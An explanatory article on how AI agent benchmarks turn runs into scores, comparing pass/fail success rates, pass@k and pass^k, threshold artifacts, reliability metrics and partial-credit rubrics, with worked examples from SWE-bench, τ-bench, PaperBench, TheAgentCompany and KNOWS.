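# Choosing metrics for AI agents: pass/fail scores, graded scores and the artifacts of thresholds

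## How an agent's work becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model produces an action, such as a command for a computer to execute. Software carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to produce its next action. The loop can repeat hundreds of times, so an agent can attempt jobs that can't be finished in a single response, such as repairing a large program or reproducing the experiment in a scientific paper. Evaluators mostly measure how well agents do such jobs with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that anyone can use to compare agents.

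An agent's attempt at a long task leaves behind commands, edited files and test output, and whoever runs the benchmark has to decide how to turn these into a number that can be compared across agents. Many benchmarks use the coarsest possible score, giving 1 if the agent met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. This can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap, or make two quite different agents look identical.

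### One coding task, from instructions to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects, each a bug report or feature request that human programmers had since resolved. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the collection, which left the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores because many of the tests reject correct work and because the solutions had leaked into models' training data. The benchmark is still a useful example because its tasks are short and public, and newer benchmarks score in much the same way.

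One of the 500 involves SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` should find the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by a prime p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The bug report gives an example with p = 17, and the only change requested is to return the missing zero.

The agent receives this report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The research group Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*. In these runs, the prompt lists the available tools (a command line, a text editor and a tool for applying changes to files) and sets a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The agent works in a sealed-off Linux environment with no network access. Epoch AI has deleted the project's later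 history from this environment so that the model cannot look up the human solution. A plausible attempt would search for the function, read it, write a small script that reproduces the missing root, edit the code and run the script again.

One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, also called a "trial", "attempt" or "sample" in the literature. Runs can be long. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports a median of 32 steps over 8,649 runs of a simple coding agent, each capped at 75 steps. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 larger programming tasks, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found a median of 150 steps for the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code. The prompts, the tools and the loop together make up the scaffold, or harness, which can affect the score considerably. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What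 skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a case where a custom scaffold raised the same model's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A score is therefore a result for the model and the scaffold together.

A scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, turns a finished run into a score. For the SymPy task, the scorer is a program that applies the agent's changes to the code and runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, to check that the fix broke nothing. An average problem in the original SWE-bench has about 121 tests, of which 9 are in the first set. The run gets a pass/fail score, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

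*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that yields no valid change therefore all count equally as failures. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, all 3,068 failed runs scored zero: 2,075 ended in an incorrect change, 820 ran into the step limit, and the other 173 ended with an empty or unusable change or a technical error.

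In the SymPy task, the human programmer's fix dealt with three bug reports, and the hidden tests check all three, but the agent sees only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often repaired the described bug correctly and still failed the tests. The scoring rule requires a score of zero in these cases, even though that score plainly misdescribes the work.

### One run's score and a success rate

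Nobody publishes a single zero or one. Evaluators average over tasks, and often over several runs of each task, and the share of runs that pass is the success rate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, sets the arithmetic out neatly because it keeps two scores side by side. Each run r at task i gets a graded score q between 0 and 1, which gives credit for requirements met, and a pass/fail score y, which is 1 only when q = 1. With N = 25 tasks and R = 8 runs of each, the two averages are

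$$\text{mean graded score} = \frac{\sum_{i,r} q_{ir}}{NR}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,r} y_{ir}}{NR},$$

where each sum takes in all 200 runs.

Both formulas return a number between 0 and 1, but only the graded score can fall strictly between them for a single run. Pass/fail scoring is all-or-nothing for one run, as its critics complain, but the success rate over many runs can take values in between. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each task as having a fixed probability that a given agent passes it. A run is then like the toss of a weighted coin, and the observed pass rate estimates that probability. In their example, an agent passes one task with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, and the easier task makes up a quarter of the work. The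 overall success probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. No run ever scores 0.35, and neither task has that probability, but the overall probability is continuous and can rise by a small amount, such as to 0.36.

So averaging restores gradations, but it doesn't show how far the failed runs got. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of two agents, one that finishes eight of ten subtasks and another that finishes only one. Both score zero, and averaging such zeros cannot separate them. The loss can be large in practice. Mehta and colleagues found that the median failed run of Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks on research work, runs that scored zero passed between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent.

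Averaging graded scores also hides how they vary across jobs. A mean of 0.5 might come from an agent that does half its jobs perfectly and fails the rest completely, or from one that leaves every job half done. The difference matters to a customer who needs finished work, because only the first agent finishes any.

Evaluators can also summarize the same record of passes and failures in more than one way. They write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k runs passes and pass^k for the probability that all k do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of the time, whose pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its pass@3 is about 98%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a bank whose customers each get one attempt should look at pass^k.

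A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate with a standard error. The public DeepSWE leaderboard listed Kimi K2.7 Code at 31.0%, but when Mehta and colleagues ran the same model in the same scaffold, it passed 30 of 113 tasks, or 26.5%.

### Where jumps can come from

Suppose a task takes 20 independent steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the run passes only if all 20 are right. The probability of a pass is then p²⁰, while the average share of steps the agent gets right is p.

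| Average share of steps right (p) | Average number of steps wrong | Probability of a pass (p²⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Over the whole table, the share of steps done correctly rises from 0.80 to 0.99, while the probability of a pass rises from almost zero to more than four in five. Improving the share from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the success rate by 11 points, while improving it from 0.95 to 0.98 raises it by 31. Nothing remarkable happened to the agents' ability around 0.95, though someone who saw only the success rates of successive models might well conclude that it had. With 5 steps instead of 20, the success rate would have crossed one half at p = 0.87, and with 100 steps at p = 0.993. A threshold artifact is a jump, plateau or tie in the scores that comes from where the pass mark lies and not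 from the agents' ability.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form. Let Z be some continuous quantity that describes how well a run went, and let τ be the pass mark. The benchmark reports

$$A = P(Z > \tau),$$

the probability that Z exceeds the mark. Z can improve smoothly from model to model while A stays near zero, shoots up as the bulk of the runs moves past τ, and flattens out near one. How abrupt this looks depends on how much runs vary: if they are all alike the curve is a cliff, and if they are spread out it is a slope. In the 20-step task Z is the number of steps done correctly (a count, so only roughly continuous) and the mark lies just below 20. Zhao adds a second route to the same appearance. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can look stagnant and then suddenly rise, although the scores on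 each kind of task, taken separately, change in a smoother way.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* how changing the pass mark changes the results of the same runs. They gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, split each task into subtasks, and scored it as a weighted average of the subtask scores. With the pass mark at 0.95, the best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 tasks (28.3%), and two models solved none. With the pass mark at 1.0, Grok 4.5 solved 19.6%, and ten models solved none.

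The steep part of the curve does reflect a real gain for some users, though. If a user needs all 20 steps done, an agent that goes from 0.95 to 0.98 per step becomes almost twice as likely to deliver. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete with success probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, that is 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 69 steps at p = 0.99, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the agent can handle. The steepness is an artifact only when people take it to show how the agent's skill grew, and that interpretation is behind much of the dispute over "emergent" abilities in language models.

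The independence assumption is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues use it only for illustration, and their own experiments are evidence against it. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, with every number and instruction supplied, and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This was partly because the models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier ones, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by this. Real agents also notice and repair errors, and failures may cluster. In the extreme case where a single misunderstanding decides all 20 steps together, the probability of a pass is p and the two columns are identical. The graded scores in the table also depend on the assumption that an agent that fails a step carries on with the next. If the first error ended the run, the average share of steps done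 would rise from about 0.20 to 0.90 over the same range of p, which is also fairly steep.

### Floor and ceiling

In the top row of the table, where p = 0.80, the probability of a pass is 0.0115, so the probability that 50 runs contain no pass is (1 − 0.0115)⁵⁰, or about 56%. An agent that gets four in five steps right would therefore score zero more often than not. A worse agent, at p = 0.70, would score zero 96% of the time, and the two would tie more than half the time. Evaluators would need about 258 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass from the better agent. Li and colleagues put the cost of running Grok 4.5 at about 11 dollars per task, and at that price 258 runs of a single task would cost roughly 2,800 dollars.

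This is the floor, the range in which nearly all runs fail and the score cannot tell agents apart. Some models are at the floor on current benchmarks. In runs by Mehta and colleagues, Kimi K2.7 Code passed none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs, but passed 7.6% of them after further training on other tasks. In Li and colleagues' results, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both score zero when the pass mark is 0.95, but their mean graded scores are 0.25 and 0.10. A reported zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has no ability. Sometimes it reflects a fault in the benchmark instead. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

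The other end is the ceiling, where nearly all runs pass. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI gave it up, and Anthropic warns that near the ceiling a large gain in capability can show up as a small gain in score. The ceiling can also be below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and judged that 59.4% of those, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If none of the 82 could be passed without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%.

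Graded scores help when agents rarely pass, but not much when agents are very good. Between the last two rows of the table, the share of steps changes by one point and the success rate by 15. An evaluator comparing two very good agents on the 20-step task would see a larger difference with pass/fail.

### Three demands and four views

People want at least three qualities in a score, and these can conflict. The first is interpretability, which means that a reader can tell what the number means. "It finished 28% of the tasks" is clear, whereas Grok 4.5's mean graded score of 0.51 needs some explanation. The second is statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. A pass/fail score has hardly any power when agents fail nearly every task. The third is fidelity, or how closely the score follows the result that people care about outside the test. *Research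 Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real programming tasks and found that code which functioned correctly was often unusable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Human reviewers can catch these problems, but they are slow and expensive, so an evaluator who hires them will probably have to accept fewer runs and less power.

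Four views compete over what to do.

- Count only complete success, because a job that is nearly finished is often worth nothing to the person who needed it.
- Score partial progress through milestones, intermediate states of a task that a scorer can check on their own, as *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) does for computer-use agents with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.
- Keep the passes and failures but use them to estimate an underlying ability, either with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together, or as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.
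- Choose tasks whose result is a quantity to begin with, such as the speed of a program, so that nobody has to draw a pass mark at all.

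## The case for counting only complete success

Much of the work that people hand to agents has little value until it is finished. If an agent asked to fix a bug finds the right function but edits it wrongly, the bug remains. A half-finished job can even do harm. If an agent cancels a traveller's old flight and then fails to book the new one, the traveller is worse off than before.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) counts only complete success. It simulates customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a company's rules while it looks up and changes records in a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the state that the designers marked as correct and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Each check gives 0 or 1 and the run's score is their product, so a correct refund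 with a missing answer scores zero. In one case, a half-done exchange of goods blocks the rest of the customer's request, so partial credit would reward the agent for the step that caused the failure.

A further reason applies to code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a benchmark should require code to pass its tests because developers judge code that way themselves, and teams usually accept new code only once it passes.

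Grading agents by the share of tests they pass works badly on SWE-bench. An average problem has about 121 tests, and all but 9 pass before the agent changes any code, so an agent that did nothing would score about 93%. Counting only those 9 would fix this, but then a fix that broke half the program could get full marks.

Early results on the same benchmark show how an easy partial measure can rank models in the wrong order. Jimenez and colleagues recorded how often a model's proposed changes could be applied to the code. The rate was 54% for SWE-Llama 13b, a small model the team had trained, and 43% for Claude 2, but Claude 2 solved almost three times as many problems (1.97% against 0.70%).

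Graded scores also depend on how the parts of a task are weighted. Suppose a rebooking has four parts: find the customer's record, find a permitted flight, change the booking and refund the difference. One agent does only the first two parts on every job. Another does all four on 40% of jobs and nothing on the rest. With equal weights, the first agent scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, although the first never completes a rebooking. If the last two parts carry 70% of the weight, the scores become 0.3 and 0.4. Neither choice of weights is obviously right, and a developer whose agent is good at looking things up will prefer equal weights. Pass/fail scoring gives 0% and 40%, which are easy to interpret and don't require anyone to choose weights.

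Some benchmarks publish a graded score but don't let it affect what counts as success. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that control a simulated two-armed robot on 30 tasks. It reports a success rate and a task score from 0 to 100, which reaches 100 only if the run succeeds. Its rule is that "partial credit never overrides an unmet terminal requirement". For instance, when the robot has to carry a tray of loose balls, the run fails if a ball leaves its circle, even if the ball later rolls back.

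Their results also give some support to the idea that an agent can be competent at the parts of a task without being competent at the whole. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7% of runs on tasks that mostly tested memory and 39.0% on tasks that mostly tested physical skill. If a combined task needed one independent success of each kind, the model should have succeeded in about 21% of runs on combined tasks, but it succeeded in 12.0%. The combined tasks are longer, though, which may explain part of the shortfall.

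### What repeated runs add

Defenders of strict scoring can accept that a single pass or failure carries very little information and ask for more runs. Running each task several times gives every task its own pass rate. From the same results, evaluators can calculate how often a first attempt succeeds (pass@1, the ordinary success rate), how often at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and how often all k succeed (pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced).

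If an agent passes a given task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators run task i some number of times n, with n at least as large as k, and count the passes cᵢ. The standard estimators over T tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

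The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction on the left is therefore the share of those picks that contain only failures, and the fraction on the right is the share that contain only passes. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they average to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test.

Putting the observed pass rate straight into pᵏ, instead of counting combinations of runs, gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. With 7 passes in 10 runs and k = 3, it gives 0.7³, or 0.34, while the unbiased estimate is 35/120, or 0.29. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one passing run can count two or three times. The same shortcut makes estimates of pass@k too low on average (0.973 here, against an unbiased 0.992).

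Evaluators also have to compute the measure for each task before averaging, because agents with the same overall success rate can behave very differently. For example, two agents could both pass 70% of the time, but Agent A passes each task with probability 0.7, while Agent B always passes half of the tasks and passes each of the others with probability 0.4.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
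| pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| pass@8 | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| pass^2 | 49% | 58% |
| pass^8 | 6% | 50% |

Raising the overall 70% to the eighth power would give 6% for both agents and miss the difference between them. For agent B, the correct chance of passing all eight runs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4⁸, which is just over 0.50. B is also much easier to use because, unlike agent A, it is reliable on half of the tasks. Running each task eight times will almost certainly show which half, since B would pass all eight runs of a given weaker task less than once in a thousand times.

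Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was under 25%. That was a bad result for a shop, but an agent that passed every task with probability 0.61 would have had a pass^8 of about 2%. A value close to 25% means that GPT-4o was already dependable on some of the tasks.

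Pass@k overstates an agent's usefulness unless somebody can pick out the successful run. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when they generated 100 attempts and kept any that passed. When they chose without the tests, taking the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. They also found that the best level of randomness in a model's output was higher when k was larger. A developer who tunes for pass@100 may therefore make an agent less dependable.

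The three measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same training. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks in five settings. Its success rate rose in all five, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. At pass@5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at pass@20 they were almost level, but the estimates of pass^k were higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu interpret these results, none of which use partial credit, as a sign that training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do and added few new ones.

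### Reliability as a separate thing to measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) goes further and examines whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. It takes four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike. Robustness is whether an agent copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much damage that does.

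The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing. They computed twelve metrics from the results, seven of which need only passes, failures and the stated confidence.

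Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Recent models predicted their own success more accurately on average and broke fewer rules. But models that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the task was reworded without changing its meaning.

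Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. The value is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when exactly half of them pass. With the true probabilities in place of p̂, agent A above would score 0.16 and agent B 0.52, which seems right. But a task that the agent always fails also scores 1. A model that goes from never passing a task to passing it half the time has become more useful, yet its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. This may be one reason they found smaller models to be as consistent as larger ones, or more so, though they suggest instead that larger models know more ways to approach a task. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because a task that the agent always fails scores 0.

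But the definition can't explain everything, because the trouble with reworded instructions shows up in a separate metric. The study's other limits are that it used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they point out that agents on realistic benchmarks fall well short of 100%. Below that level, how much reliability matters depends on who checks the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews every change, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds with nobody watching.

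### Where strict scoring runs into trouble

When an agent never passes a task, evaluators learn hardly more from twenty pass/fail runs than from one. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 45 of its 2,294 problems and ChatGPT-3.5 solved about 4. Some evaluators have responded to low pass rates by also reporting partial success. Chen and colleagues say that the designers of APPS, an older set of coding problems, added the share of tests passed only because so few solutions were fully correct. Chen and colleagues chose not to use that measure.

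Graded scores can also stay near zero when agents make very little progress. On the combined robot tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini-4-Argon each had no successes in 300 runs, and their average task scores were 0.3 and 0.1 out of 100.

Pass@k can widen the gaps between weak agents' scores, and pass^k can do the same for strong agents. Two weak agents that pass 1% and 3% of the time on every task have pass@8 scores of 8% and 22%. Two strong agents that pass 97% and 99% of the time have pass^8 scores of 78% and 92%. The wider gaps are easier to see, but they come from the same runs, and the margins of error grow too.

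Pass^k also makes threshold artifacts worse. In the 20-step task from the previous section, eight passes in a row require 160 correct steps. If steps are independent, the ordinary success rate rises from 10% to 90% as the probability of getting a step right goes from 0.89 to 0.995. Pass^8 makes the same rise between 0.986 and 0.999. In a plot of pass^8 for successive models, the jump should therefore come later and look more sudden.

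A deeper objection is that someone has to decide what counts as "complete". Chen and colleagues' HumanEval benchmark has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Pass@1 then fell by up to 19.3%, although the code was no worse than before.

SWE-bench's rule is less strict than it sounds. If a model's changes are too badly formatted to apply, a program tries to repair them before the tests start. In one set of results, 302 of the 988 Claude 2 submissions that applied had needed this repair. Jimenez and colleagues could reasonably have given all 302 a zero. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton group warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and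 colleagues left those tasks out, accuracy rose significantly. Yao and colleagues concede that even with a correct answer key, an agent can score 1 without doing everything properly.

Defenders can answer that graded scoring needs more such lines, one for every milestone, and that each can be wrong. This is true, but an agent loses only a fraction of a point to a faulty milestone, rather than credit for the whole task, as it would if the final check were faulty.

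Defenders of pass/fail scores answer the floor and ceiling problems by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Huang and colleagues offer each robot task at three levels with the same goal. On the combined tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 26% of runs at the easy level, 7% at the middle level and 3% at the hard level. The easy level is informative about that model, although the hard level gives almost no information. When a benchmark becomes too easy, evaluators can replace it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of automated bug fixing, lists SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer among the successors with longer and harder problems.

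Using easier tasks works best when evaluators know roughly how good the agents are. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 problems, partly to give early systems problems they might solve, but Claude 2 scored only 3% on it, compared with 2% on the full benchmark. Results on new tasks also can't be compared with older results. And an evaluator who needs to know how close agents are to doing a particular hard job, such as breaking into a well-defended network, can't swap it for an easier one.

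## The case for scoring partial progress

Evaluators can judge how close agents are to doing a hard job by looking at how far the failed runs got. If an agent fails after doing nine tenths of the work, its developer may have only one weakness to fix, and someone tracking a dangerous ability would want to know about that agent well before it succeeds. On long tasks, failed runs may be the only ones available.

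*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. The work takes human experts at least several days, and pass/fail scoring would have been useless. Starace and colleagues didn't expect even the papers' original code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs, so they gave credit for each of 8,316 separate requirements. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours (taking the best of three attempts), against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Partial scores also showed that o1 was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, and that the people overtook it after about a day.

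Partial credit can also show whether a change to an agent had an effect. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, studied "skills", written procedures that an agent can consult while it works. Three runs of one sales-analysis task all failed, but scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on a checklist of the task's requirements. The log of the best run showed that it met all nine requirements, but the official test still rejected the saved file. Qin and colleagues then compared 1,946 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had a skill. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so a pass/fail score showed no change. The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. The failures clearly differed, but since the two shares are nearly equal and each pair compares only two runs, much of the difference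 may be ordinary variation between runs.

### How benchmarks compute partial credit

An early version is the progress rate, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, applied to household, game, web and tool-use tasks. They split each goal into K subgoals. After step t, the progress rate is

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k),$$

where $s_i$ is the state of the environment after step i, and f is 1 if that state matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, and each subgoal is worth a quarter. Because of the maximum, the rate never falls, so an agent that later undoes its work keeps the credit. On average over all tasks, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, which are hard to tell apart, but their progress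 rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

Many later benchmarks check what the agent leaves behind. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) gives each check a weight and reports the share of the total weight a run earns. Its checks cover files, emails, replies and the final state of services such as calendars, but never the model's hidden reasoning. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) averages the share of checkpoints completed in each task, so a task with two checkpoints counts as much as a task with ten. For long simulated scenarios, the UK AI Security Institute simply reports the number of steps the agent completed.

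The "Graceful Degradation Score" of *Beyond pass@1* is a weighted sum over subtasks,

$$\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[\text{subtask } i \text{ done correctly}], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

One of its tasks is to fix a program that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests earn 0.20 each.

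PaperBench needs more structure because a single paper can have over a thousand requirements. Its rubric is a tree. The top node says that the paper's main contributions have been replicated, the nodes below it cover individual contributions, and the nodes at the bottom (the "leaves") are requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Each leaf scores 0 or 1. Every node v above the leaves gets the weighted average of its children,

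$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \, s(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c},$$

and the score of the top node is the score of the run. Some leaves ask whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. The last kind would be enough to define a successful replication. Starace and colleagues added the others so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted to reward progress and still favour finished work strongly. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a number of points. The score is

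$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A failed run can therefore never reach 0.5. The best model in their results from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. From these two figures one can work out that it earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points on average, and that its failed runs earned about 26%.

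Half of Xu and colleagues' score still depends on a pass mark, so it reduces threshold artifacts but doesn't remove them. In the 20-step task from the first section, raising the probability of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.98 would raise the share of steps done by 8 points, the success rate by 55 points and their score by 31 points.

### One run under five rules

Suppose an agent has to write a short market report. The title page has 2 checks, the table of figures has 3 and the text has 5. The agent gets only one figure in the table wrong, so it passes 2 of 2 checks on the title page, 2 of 3 on the table and 5 of 5 on the text.

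| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success | one check failed | 0 |
| Rule of Xu and colleagues, one point per check | 0.5 × 9/10 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.45 |
| Share of whole checkpoints | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 | 0.67 |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (1 + 2/3 + 1)/3 | 0.89 |
| Share of checks | 9/10 | 0.90 |

The same report with the same mistake scores from 0 to 0.90. A rubric tree with equal weights gives the same score as the average checkpoint fraction. If the table carried half the weight, the tree would give 0.83.

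The rules can also rank two runs differently. Suppose one agent finishes the title page and the table but writes no text, and another misses one check in each of the three parts. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0 on whole checkpoints, but the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.70 on the share of checks. Their average checkpoint fractions are almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.66. Whole checkpoints suit a customer who can use a finished part on its own, while the share of checks is more useful to a developer who wants to see small improvements.

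How much this matters with real agents is visible in the KNOWS benchmark, which Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, built from 110 tasks. An agent has to search the live web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office software. An average task has about 6 checkpoints and 25 checks. Gill and colleagues scored the same runs by four of the rules above (all but the mixed one), with these results in per cent:

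| Agent | Strict success | Whole checkpoints | Share of checks | Average checkpoint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 2.7 | 35.4 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.5, text and screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0 | 12.6 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
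| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 17.0 |

Comet's score could be 3% or 70%, depending on the rule, but the agents' ranking hardly changes. The only difference is that fourth and fifth place swap between whole checkpoints and the two looser rules. Strict success, by contrast, leaves six of the seven agents tied at zero. It would also have hidden the effect of giving Claude Opus 4.7 screenshots as well as text, which raised its average checkpoint fraction from 17.0% to 42.5%.

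Rankings are less stable on smaller sets of tasks. On the 25 document tasks, ChatGPT Atlas ranks second by whole checkpoints, fourth by average checkpoint fraction and fifth by share of checks. The overall ranking on KNOWS still seems fairly stable whichever partial score one uses. But a score of "65%" means little without the scoring rule, and comparing it with a percentage from another benchmark would be a mistake.

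### When agents already pass some tasks

Partial scores add less when the success rate is well above zero. *Beyond pass@1* reports both scores for ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three runs per task. The averages over the ten models were:

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.76 | 0.81 |
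| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Over 120 minutes | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10 as tasks get longer, then shrinks to 0.06 on the longest ones, which only partly fits the paper's interpretation that it widens on long tasks. On the longest tasks, the two scores rank the models almost identically, and only the neighbours Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B swap places.

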